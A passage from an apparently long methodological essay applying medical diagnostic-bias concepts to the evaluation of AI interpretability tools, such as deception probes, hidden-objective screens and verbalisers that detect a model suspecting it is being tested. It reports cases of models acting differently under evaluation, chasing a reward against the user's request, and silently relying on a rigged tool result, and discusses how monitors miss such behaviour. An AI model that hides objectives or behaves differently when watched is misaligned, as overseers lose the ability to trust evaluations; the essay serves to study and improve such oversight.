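Researchers can face a similar choice when they use features to study transcripts. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features to find out how a language model's behaviour changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. One hypothesis was that the model increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon or an emperor. To test a hypothesis, they gave a language model judge two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The hypothesis passed if telling the judge about it significantly improved the judge's answers.

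In one version of the test, the sample that was supposed to show the behaviour came from text on which the feature had fired, and the other sample was random. Of the 29 hypotheses built from groups of related features, 26 passed. This is good evidence that the hypotheses describe a real difference when the feature fires. It does not show how useful they are for ordinary samples, because a hypothesis about a Napoleon persona, for example, does not help date a sample that never mentions Napoleon. Yan and colleagues also ran a version in which both samples were random, which is the appropriate test of whether the hypotheses are useful for ordinary samples.

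### Staged assessment of whole models

A developer can use the same design for whole models. The developer runs a quick screen on every new model, which might involve measuring activity in features linked to deception or having an auditing agent question the model for an hour, and investigates further only if the result is worrying.

Suppose a developer screens 40 models, four of which have a hidden objective. The screen flags six models, including two of the four, and a longer investigation of those six finds both objectives. The developer learns that a third of its flags were correct, but it can't tell that the screen missed half of the hidden objectives, because nobody investigated the other 34 models.

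There is no verification bias yet, because the developer has made no claim about the screen's sensitivity. The bias would appear if the developer argued that the screen is reliable because it caught both of the known hidden objectives. The developer would then be reporting a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 50%.

Years of use without serious complaints would be some evidence that the other 34 models were correctly cleared, but a deployment record is a different reference standard from an investigation, and a weaker one. An objective that affects behaviour only in unusual circumstances could easily go unreported, and the model would then be wrongly counted as a true negative. Treating a clean deployment record as equivalent to an investigation causes differential verification bias, which here probably makes the screen look better than it is.

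### Why a clean result is hard to check

The main obstacle to checking unflagged transcripts is the resources it takes. Whole models are also hard to check because, when nothing is flagged, there is no specific place to look. Doctors face the same problem in the example described by de Groot and colleagues, when a PET scan for metastases shows no hotspot to biopsy.

The PET scan determines both whether doctors take tissue and where they take it. After a clean scan, even a doctor willing to take any risk would not know where to put the needle. The obstacle is different in another example from de Groot and colleagues, in which doctors avoid angiography, an invasive imaging test, in patients who are unlikely to have a blood clot in the lung. Angiography would work on those patients, but doctors consider the risk unjustified.

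An interpretability tool can play the same double role. If it finds a feature that seems to represent a concealed goal, auditors can suppress the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes, or write prompts that should bring out the goal. If it finds nothing, they have no particular feature to suppress or prompt to try. They can still search widely, but that search may also miss things, and its sensitivity is probably unknown too.

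Flagged models can also be misclassified. A biopsy that finds no cancer in a hotspot doesn't rule out cancer elsewhere in the patient. Likewise, auditors who find an innocent explanation for a suspicious feature have ruled out one lead, but the model could still have a hidden objective unrelated to that feature. If they record the model as free of hidden objectives, the "behaviour absent" column of their table may contain errors even among the models they investigated.

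This difficulty is smaller for features, as it is for transcripts, because a person can look for texts about coffee without knowing when a coffee feature fires.

### When checking flagged cases is enough

One defence of these practices is that time is limited and flagged cases are the best place to spend it. This is right for triage, which means deciding what to look at first. In the running example, reading the 150 flagged transcripts finds 60 deceptive ones. Reading 150 random transcripts would find about 15, and reading 150 unflagged ones would find about 7.

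The defence also works for showing that a behaviour exists. One transcript of a model clearly deceiving a user is enough, however the researchers found it. Templeton and colleagues present their four hand-picked features to show that interpretable features exist, not that most features are interpretable.

Flagged cases can support some comparisons between tools. Suppose two probes run on the same 1,000 transcripts, and reviewers read everything that either one flags. If the first probe's flags include 60 deceptive transcripts and the second's include 45, the first is a third more sensitive. This holds whatever the total number of deceptive transcripts is, because the total is the same for both probes. The comparison does not show how sensitive either probe is, since 60 and 45 could be most of the deceptive transcripts or a small fraction of them.

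The defence fails when someone wants to say that unflagged cases are clean. Suppose again that reviewers read all 150 flagged transcripts without error, find 60 deceptive ones and leave the other 850 unread. Their results fit every row of this table equally well:

| Deceptive transcripts among the 850 unread | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of unread transcripts that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
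| 0 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 40 | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| 240 | 20% | 87% | 28% |

Specificity barely changes, so a team confident that deception is uncommon can estimate specificity fairly well. But sensitivity and the share of unread transcripts that are deceptive vary enormously, and both figures matter to someone who wants to rely on a clean result.

A clean result for a single model is less reassuring when the screen's sensitivity is lower. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the screen's specificity is 90%. If the screen's sensitivity is 95%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If its sensitivity is 60%, the chance falls only to about 5%. If its sensitivity is 10%, the screen flags models with and without a hidden objective equally often, and the chance stays at 10%. A developer that has investigated only flagged models cannot estimate the sensitivity,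 so it cannot tell how much reassurance a clean result should give.

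## Incorporation bias: what it is and what it is not

A team that reads every transcript avoids partial verification bias, but its accuracy figures can still have incorporation bias if the tool's output influenced which transcripts were labeled deceptive. The output is then compared with labels it helped determine, which can make the tool look more accurate than it is.

### How a test gets into its own reference standard

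Incorporation bias is clearest when the test being evaluated is also the entire reference standard. If deception is defined as a high score on a probe, the probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 100% whatever it measures. Few people would write down such a definition, but they can adopt one without noticing when the target condition is hard to observe. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* finds this problem in all three police studies it examines. Officers used a field sobriety test to establish that a driver was impaired, and none of the studies measured impairment in any other way, so the sobriety test was both index test and reference standard.

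The circularity did not extend to whether a driver had taken a drug. Two of the studies checked this with blood or urine tests, and the third used a record of the doses given. But traces of a drug can remain in the body for hours or days after its effects wear off, so these checks could not replace a measure of impairment.

More often, the index test is one part of a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) defines such a standard as a fixed rule that turns the results of two or more tests into a diagnosis, and recommends using one where no single test is good enough. Incorporation bias arises only if the index test is one of the components.

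UCSF gives acute pancreatitis as an example. A common definition requires at least two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of amylase or lipase. A study that uses this definition to measure how well amylase and lipase detect pancreatitis is partly comparing the tests with themselves. A review of ten studies of these and other tests rated five at high risk of bias and five at unclear risk, because of a lack of blinding, the choice of reference standard or both.

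Review bias arises when the expert who gives the verdict has seen the test result. It is hard to avoid when investigators take the treating doctor's final diagnosis as the truth, since the doctor probably used the test. Kohn and colleagues point out that such a study measures how well the test predicts the doctor's diagnosis rather than the disease itself.

### The combining rule decides which figure is inflated

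In the running example, the tool flags 60 of 100 deceptive transcripts and 90 of 900 honest ones. Suppose the team adds a behavioural check, such as asking the model the same question in a setting where it has no reason to lie. The check flags 70 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and none of the honest ones. Its errors are independent of the tool's, so it finds 70% of the deceptive transcripts the tool flags and 70% of those the tool misses.

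| Positive on | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and check | 42 | 0 |
| Tool only | 18 | 90 |
| Check only | 28 | 0 |
| Neither | 12 | 810 |

The tool's apparent accuracy depends on what the team takes as the truth:

| What counts as deceptive | Number counted | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deception | 100 | 60/100 = 60% | 810/900 = 90% |
| Check is positive | 70 | 42/70 = 60% | 822/930 = 88% |
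| Tool or check is positive | 178 | 150/178 = 84% | 822/822 = 100% |
| Tool and check are both positive | 42 | 42/42 = 100% | 850/958 = 89% |

The estimates are nearly right when the tool is judged against the check alone. Specificity comes out slightly too low because the tool caught 18 deceptive transcripts that the check missed, and these count as false alarms.

If either positive result is enough to label a transcript deceptive, every flagged transcript is deceptive by definition. The tool's 90 false alarms then count as correct detections, and its specificity is 100%. If both results must be positive, every unflagged transcript is honest by definition, so the tool's 40 misses count as correct negatives and its sensitivity is 100%.

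A tool also scores better under the "either" rule if it flags more. A coin toss that flags 500 of the 1,000 transcripts would have 93% sensitivity (500/535) and 100% specificity, better than the real tool. Under the "both" rule, it would have 100% sensitivity but only 52% specificity, so readers could at least see that it flags far too much.

A rule with three components need not produce a figure of exactly 100%, which ought to make readers suspicious. Suppose the team adds a second behavioural check, as good as the first and independent of it and of the tool, and counts a transcript as deceptive if any two of the three are positive, as in the pancreatitis definition. A deceptive transcript that the tool flags then needs only one positive check to be counted as deceptive, and about 55 of the 60 have one, while an unflagged deceptive transcript needs two, and only about 20 of the 40 have both.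 The tool's apparent sensitivity is about 74% and its specificity about 90%, neither of which looks odd.

Kohn and colleagues say that incorporation raises both sensitivity and specificity, whereas Catalog of Bias says that it can raise or lower them. They differ because Kohn and colleagues compare the results with those from an independent reference standard. Adding the tool to the check under either of the two simple rules turns some disagreements into agreements and creates no new disagreements, so neither sensitivity nor specificity can fall below its value with the check alone.

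Both figures can still fall below the true sensitivity if the check is bad enough. Suppose the check also wrongly labels 200 honest transcripts deceptive, 20 of them flagged and 180 unflagged. The tool's sensitivity would be 62/270, or 23%, against the check alone and 150/358, or 42%, under the "either" rule. Both are well below the true 60%.

Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from a child's brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the surgeons had almost certainly looked at the scans. Worster and Carpenter conclude that incorporation bias matters little here because the scans performed poorly anyway. This is reasonable if the surgeons were usually right. If they often operated on shunts that worked,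 the scans might have looked inaccurate because the reference standard was unreliable.

The typical size of incorporation bias is unclear. Catalog of Bias mentions odds ratios that were 60% higher on average, but that figure comes from studies that used two or more reference standards, which is a different problem.

### Experts who see the result

Review bias can arise even with careful reviewers if some cases are hard to judge. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 transcripts with the tool's flags visible. They judge 900 correctly from the text, but cannot decide on the other 100 and go along with the tool on those. Of these 100 hard transcripts, 20 are deceptive and 80 are honest. The tool is as accurate on hard transcripts as on easy ones, so it flags 12 of the deceptive ones and 8 of the honest ones.

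The reviewers label 100 transcripts deceptive, which is the correct total, but 8 of those transcripts are not deceptive and the reviewers miss 8 that are. The tool's apparent sensitivity rises from 60% to 68%, and its apparent specificity from 90% to 91%. The bias would be larger with more hard cases.

*Rapid Measurement of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide in the Emergency Diagnosis of Heart Failure* (Maisel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2002) examined how well a blood test for a hormone released by a strained heart could identify heart failure in 1,586 patients who came to hospital short of breath. Two cardiologists decided from the medical records which patients had heart failure. They did not see the blood test results, but they did see a radiologist's reading of the chest X-ray.

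An enlarged heart on the X-ray matched the cardiologists' diagnosis in 81% of patients, and the blood test matched it in 83%. Kohn and colleagues say the X-ray result shows only that the cardiologists relied heavily on heart size. That may be slightly too harsh, since the cardiologists had other evidence, including ultrasound scans of many patients' hearts, and would have had reason to disregard a misleading X-ray. But we can't tell from the 81% figure how much of the agreement is circular.

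Blinding protected the blood test's figure from this bias, but the comparison favoured the X-ray, which the cardiologists had seen. The blood test still came out two percentage points ahead, so its real advantage is probably larger. The cardiologists also saw two standard scores based on symptoms and signs, which agreed with their verdicts in only 73% and 67% of patients.

The same bias can affect a comparison between a new tool and an old one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker, as a test for serious infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference standard included the test that procalcitonin was being compared with, such as C-reactive protein. A team comparing a new probe with an existing text classifier would make the same mistake if it had used the classifier to help label the transcripts.

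Knowing the result of the reference standard can also influence how someone reads the test. Worster and Carpenter count this as incorporation too. Their example is a doctor who finds signs of a poor blood supply on a heart tracing after learning that a blood test points to heart damage. The review of the police studies calls it test review bias. In one of those studies, officers knew beforehand that the people they examined would have taken drugs, and from which categories.

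Knowing whether a transcript is deceptive cannot change a probe's score, because the score is a number that needs no interpretation. An activation verbaliser produces text that someone has to interpret, and a reader who already knows that the transcript is deceptive may find a hint of concealment in an ambiguous sentence.

### Checking again only where the tool disagrees

Researchers who distrust their reference standard sometimes recheck the cases where it disagrees with the index test. Naaktgeboren and colleagues call this discrepant analysis and strongly discourage it, because rechecking these cases can only increase agreement.

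Rechecking only the disagreements can mislead even if the recheck is perfect. In the running example, the tool and the first behavioural check disagree on 136 transcripts. Only the tool calls 108 of them deceptive, and only the check calls the other 28 deceptive. Suppose experts reread all 136 without error, find that 18 of the 108 are deceptive, and agree with the check on the other 118. The tool's apparent sensitivity rises from 42/70, which happens to be the correct 60%, to 60/88, or 68%. Its apparent specificity rises from 88% to 90%, which is about right.

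Every new verdict is correct, but the sensitivity estimate is worse than before. The experts reread only the transcripts on which the tool and the check disagreed, so they never reread the 12 deceptive transcripts that both had missed. The experts may not know how the tool judged the transcripts they reread, but the tool's verdicts still affected the final labels by determining which transcripts got a second reading. Discrepant analysis therefore partly resembles both incorporation and differential verification.

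### Telling incorporation bias from similar problems

A tool can agree too well with its reference standard for reasons other than incorporation. Two experiments help find the cause. One is to give the reviewers, or the combining rule, a false result from the tool for the same transcript and see whether the verdict changes. The other is to score the unchanged tool on new transcripts against the same reference standard.

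| Problem | Does a false tool result change verdicts? | Do the figures drop on new cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation bias | Yes, some of them | No |
| Correlated errors | No | No |
| Circular selection | No | Yes |
| Training on the reference standard's labels | No | Only if the original test used training cases |

#### Correlated errors

A reference standard can still be wrong even if it excludes the tool being tested. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) note that blood culture, the usual reference standard for typhoid, detects only about half of cases. In a hypothetical example, they combine it with fever and a second laboratory test. The composite detects 74% of cases, but it correctly rules out typhoid in only 88% of people without it.

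A reference standard's errors tend to make a tool look worse than it is if they are independent of the tool's errors, but they can make it look better if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Kohn and colleagues illustrate the second case with a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A PCR test, which looks for the bacterium's DNA, found ten of the 27. A laboratory culture found eight, and five of those were also positive on PCR. Measured against the culture, PCR has a sensitivity of 5/8, or 62.5%, but its true sensitivity is 10/27, or 37%.

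Correlated errors between PCR and culture aren't incorporation bias, because a PCR result has no effect on whether bacteria grow in a dish. Both tests presumably do better when a patient carries more bacteria, which could make their errors correlate. But the evidence for a correlation is weak. If the tests erred independently, we would expect about three patients to be positive on both, and five or more would be positive on both by chance about 9% of the time.

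Incorporation bias may have inflated the 37% figure. The investigators used PCR, along with culture and an antibody test, to decide who had whooping cough, and they assumed a positive PCR was always correct. If some of the ten positives were wrong, PCR's true sensitivity would be lower still.

Lu and colleagues note that the errors of a test and its reference standard can be correlated only if both make errors. When both are imperfect, their errors are often unlikely to be independent. Storey and colleagues doubt that typhoid tests err independently, because the tests detect related substances or use related methods. Blinding does not help with this dependence. Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest choosing component tests that examine different biological aspects of a disease. For a deception probe, the equivalent would be a check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as the model's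 behavior when it has no reason to lie.

Correlated errors are a particular problem when comparing tests. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of two tests scored against the same imperfect reference standard. The estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference standard's and the other test's errors were not. This could happen when a language model is the reference standard and the tools being compared are a similar model and a probe.

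#### Circular selection

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Neuroscientists also call this "double dipping", and *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues on the problem. This is easy to do with brain recordings because they contain so many places and moments to choose from. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes a study whose investigators said they chose which time windows to analyse after looking at the differences between conditions.

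A sparse autoencoder offers at least as much choice. Suppose a researcher has 20 correctly labeled transcripts, half of them deceptive, and looks through 1,000 features for the one that best separates the two groups. Even if every feature fires at random on half of all transcripts, about six will match the labels on 16 or more of the 20. The researcher could report a deception detector that is at least 80% accurate, but it would be right only half the time on new transcripts.

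There is no incorporation bias in this example, because the labels are perfect and were assigned without using the feature. The mistake was to report accuracy on the transcripts used to choose the feature. Testing on an independent set of transcripts would reveal that mistake, but it would not reveal incorporation bias, because the tool would help decide the verdicts on those transcripts too.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results is a milder form of the same mistake. Of the 18 studies of newborns, 16 did this. A study can have both problems, and setting the threshold in advance would not correct a reference standard that includes the test.

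#### A tool trained on the reference standard's labels

The same people often label a probe's training data and later judge whether the probe works. This is not incorporation bias if they label new transcripts without seeing the probe's scores, because the probe then has no effect on their verdicts.

Scoring the probe on its own training transcripts would be a mistake, because it may have memorised details of them. As with circular selection, the remedy is to use new transcripts.

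A probe trained on the judges' labels may learn their mistakes and repeat them on new transcripts, which makes its errors correlate with theirs. Suppose 30 of 100 deceptive transcripts contain lies of omission, which the judges never recognise and so label honest. A probe trained on labels with the same error flags 60 of the other 70 and none of the 30. Its sensitivity is 86% (60/70) measured against the judges' labels, but its true sensitivity is 60%. Blinding the judges or having them label more transcripts would not reveal this error, but a check that can detect lies of omission would.

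## Where the same feature defines and detects a behaviour

A careful reader who knows the facts can find a lie of omission in a transcript, but a suspicion that a model never states may leave no trace in the text. To detect such a suspicion, researchers have to read it from the model's activations, and they then need something to check that reading against.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, so developers want to know when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suspected this without saying so.

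A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely, which does not require the text to be true.

In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to retire it and is having an affair. The model does not blackmail him, and it never mentions a test in its reasoning. But the verbaliser's text includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

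To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random words or word fragments from the model's responses in each transcript and used the verbaliser to describe the activation at each. A grading model then checked the descriptions for references to an evaluation, and marked a transcript as aware if at least one description contained one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

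That 97% shows that the grading model reads descriptions much as people do, but not that the descriptions are right about the model being studied. The rule is also sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. The tool flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, a coding assistant, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms therefore seem to be uncommon in ordinary coding work.

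The rate also depends on what the grading model counts as awareness. It counted a description that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" but not one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam. GPQA is a well-known science benchmark, and a model might represent a question as similar to GPQA without suspecting that it is being tested.

According to CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough*, Anthropic reports test awareness in 26% of cases on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% in a test involving destructive code, and under 1% in real use. These rates do not measure the tool's sensitivity. On SWE-bench, the sensitivity would be 26% if the model suspected a test in every case, but could be anything from 0% to 52% if it suspected a test in half of them.

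The rate at which the verbaliser flags evaluation awareness is not a measure of accuracy, so it has no incorporation bias. The bias would appear if someone defined evaluation awareness as whatever the verbaliser flags and then called the verbaliser accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by treating the model's belief as unobservable and testing whether the rate changes when they use test transcripts instead of ordinary ones, steer the model towards or away from awareness, or rewrite test prompts to be more realistic. The rate changed as predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model barely mentioned a test.

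The researchers know which transcripts came from tests and which prompts they rewrote without relying on the verbaliser's reports. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The results therefore support the claim that the tool detects some difference between tests and ordinary use much more strongly than the claim that it detects a belief. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, makes this distinction easy to miss by describing activations as encoding Claude's thoughts.

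The model's own statements offer another partial check. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), gives these figures for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns in behavioural audits |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
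| Both internal signs and a statement | 0.3% |

The model said it suspected a test in 1.1% of turns. The internal reading also showed clear signs of suspicion in only 0.3% of turns, or about 27% of those where the model said so. This is a rough guess at sensitivity, because these turns may not be typical of all turns in which the model suspects a test, and some may have ended up in the ambiguous group. Clear internal signs were about four times as common when the model stated its suspicion as when it didn't. The two measures are therefore related, but an auditor using only the internal reading would have missed most of the stated cases.

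### Does a verbaliser read the model or the transcript?

A verbaliser could recover the gist of a transcript from the activation and then infer from that gist that the scenario looks like a test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model and asks the model to continue a prompt. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations. A typical question was what currency is used in a country mentioned in the input. Li and colleagues compared both methods with the same language model answering from the input text alone.

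| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as LIT on most tasks. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has learned anything about the model beyond its input text.

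There is no incorporation bias here, because the dollar is the currency of the United States regardless of the verbaliser's output. But the verbaliser has learned this fact itself, so it can answer correctly even if the model under study has not learned it.

Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, to separate its knowledge from the verbaliser's. When people's attributes matched what their names suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3%, and when both names and attributes were fantasy, it was zero. A separate check confirmed that the model under study had learned the fantasy facts. In the shuffled case, the verbaliser's answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned.

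The reverse experiment gave the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study. A faithful verbaliser should then fail, but LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the low end of this range, but it is a less plausible explanation for 45%.

These experiments used fairly small models and older methods, so they don't show that natural language autoencoders fail in the same way. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tasks. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better. Since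 a summary of a conversation is usually enough to tell it from other conversations, near-perfect matching is weak evidence about what else the descriptions contain.

Checking a description by reconstructing the activation from it has the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims: that a state is active on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The check counts in favour of the second only if its wording brings the reconstructed activation closer to the original, and a false claim could do that just as well.

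Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this. Deleting true claims about the input hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy, and false claims on a related topic helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved.

One way to rule out text inversion is to hold the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* uses model organisms that each hint at a secret word without saying it. Three of them share the same original model and the same prompt, so if a verbaliser names the right word from the prompt alone, the word must have come from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing the difference between each organism's activations and those of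 its original model recovered the word for most organisms.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead looks for knowledge that a model cannot or will not state. One task is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The essay collection records each writer's native language. For comparison, the researchers also ask the model directly, using 32 phrasings and giving it either the essay or the verbaliser's descriptions.

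For evaluation awareness, the matching comparison would be to ask a similar language model whether each transcript looks like a test. If its answers matched the verbaliser's flags, the flags might add no information beyond the transcript. They could still be correct, because the model under study might have reached the same conclusion from the same text.

Correlated errors also make the comparison harder. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and learned its style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. If Claude models tend to see contrived stories as tests, several of them could agree and all be wrong about what the model under study suspected. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a later assessment, in which the evaluators came largely from one model family, and argues that the assessment underestimates evaluation awareness. In the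 card, Anthropic reports some concerning hints of evaluation awareness, with only modest effects on behaviour.

### When the source of a prompt supplies the label

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau label a prompt as an evaluation if it came from a benchmark, and as ordinary use if it came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The labels depend only on the prompt's source, so no activation can influence them.

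One probe was built from 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is its position along that direction. The test used 100 prompts from WildChat and 100 from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In all six models, the area under the curve was above 0.7 at the best layer.

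The test used different prompts from those that produced the direction, but choosing the best layer by its test score is still mildly circular. With 100 prompts of each kind, a useless probe's area under the ROC curve would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 60 independent layers would then reach about 0.6 by luck. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain a score of 0.7, especially since Heidari and colleagues repeated the test with ten different samples. Anyone choosing a layer in advance should still expect a lower score, because the probe did worse than chance at several layers.

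The larger problem is that a prompt's source doesn't show whether the model suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 40 of 100 benchmark prompts and in none of 100 ordinary ones. If the prompts are labelled by source, a perfect detector of suspicion would have a sensitivity of only 40%, whereas a detector of benchmark formatting could reach 100%. Choosing a detector by these labels would favour the one for formatting, even though the aim is to detect suspicion.

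Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe with what the models wrote. They collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer.

The ratings offer little support for the probe, because random directions did better in four of the six models. A correlation of 0.19 is less weak than it looks, though, because if only 6% of responses are rated above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them at the top would have a correlation of about 0.4.

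### Steering along the same direction

Researchers often respond to such doubts by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and seeing what the model does. Heidari and colleagues did this in four of the models, and pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. GPT-5.4 rated only the text, so the probe's score did not affect the rating.

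Steering provides independent evidence of what happens when someone adds the direction. A detector's accuracy depends on when the direction occurs naturally, so steering results cannot be used to calculate its sensitivity or specificity. Similarly, injecting adrenaline can make a person anxious, but a high adrenaline level is a poor test for anxiety because exercise raises it too.

Adding Heidari and colleagues' direction may also affect a model much as a prompt would. The direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so it isn't surprising that adding it makes a model write about evaluation.

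In the first of two experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that illustrate the issue, the verbaliser's text suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The rhyme changed about half the time, but the steering might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

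That explanation does not apply to the second experiment. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt shows that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even one. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text to describe a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference between the original and edited text produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction, even though the edit did not name a particular number to produce.

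Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captures what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the steered model responds as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the state affects the choice but could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

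Steering is weaker evidence when researchers measure the result with the tool they are testing, as in the test that steered Opus 4.6 towards awareness and then read its activations with the verbaliser. This is like adding a known substance to a blood sample to check that an assay responds. A failure would be strong evidence against the assay, but a success would show only that it can detect the substance, not how many patients it would miss.

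A change in behaviour can also have more than one explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing representations of evaluation awareness made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic mentions two possible explanations: the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or the same representations may help it recognise misuse in general, so suppressing them would make it less cautious in real use as well. Thezvi suggests that testing which is right should not be very hard.

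### Can only internal evidence define an internal state?

One objection is that no reference standard for a suspicion could be independent of the activations, because a suspicion is an internal state and only internal evidence can show whether it is there.

Two pieces of internal evidence can be independent in the sense that matters for incorporation bias. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer earlier and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, pointed to the same explanation. Both methods use activations, so their errors may be correlated, but a false description from the verbaliser would not have changed the graph.

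Internal states also have causes and effects that people can observe. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbaliser's text suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that existed independently of the verbaliser, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

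Psychologists have checked reports of internal states in a similar way. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could not observe the participants' real reasons, but a record of the original choice showed that some of the explanations were wrong.

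Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are available mainly where the tool is least needed. Researchers can often trace an odd habit to its training data, but they have no record to compare against for a hidden objective in a deployed model. This limits what anyone can currently show, but it doesn't justify defining evaluation awareness as whatever the verbaliser flags.

A researcher who wants to keep such a definition can drop the claim about accuracy and test whether the measure predicts anything else. For example, it might predict that making the prompts more realistic changes a model's behaviour more in flagged transcripts than in unflagged ones. That prediction could be false, so confirming it would be some evidence for the measure.

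### Features found by comparing two models

Researchers can also look for a feature linked to a behaviour by comparing a model that has the behaviour with one that doesn't. Suppose they fine-tune an ordinary model until it is misaligned, run both versions on the same prompts, and find that one of 20,000 features is much more active in the misaligned version. They call it a misalignment feature and want to use it to recognise other misaligned models. Whether a test of the feature is fair depends on which data they used to choose it and who or what decides that a model is misaligned.

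| How they test the feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Same two models, same prompts | Circular selection |
| Same two models, new prompts | Still only two cases, however many prompts they use |
| New models, with misalignment judged from behaviour | A fair test, if they chose the feature beforehand |
| New models, counted as misaligned if the feature is active | Incorporation bias |

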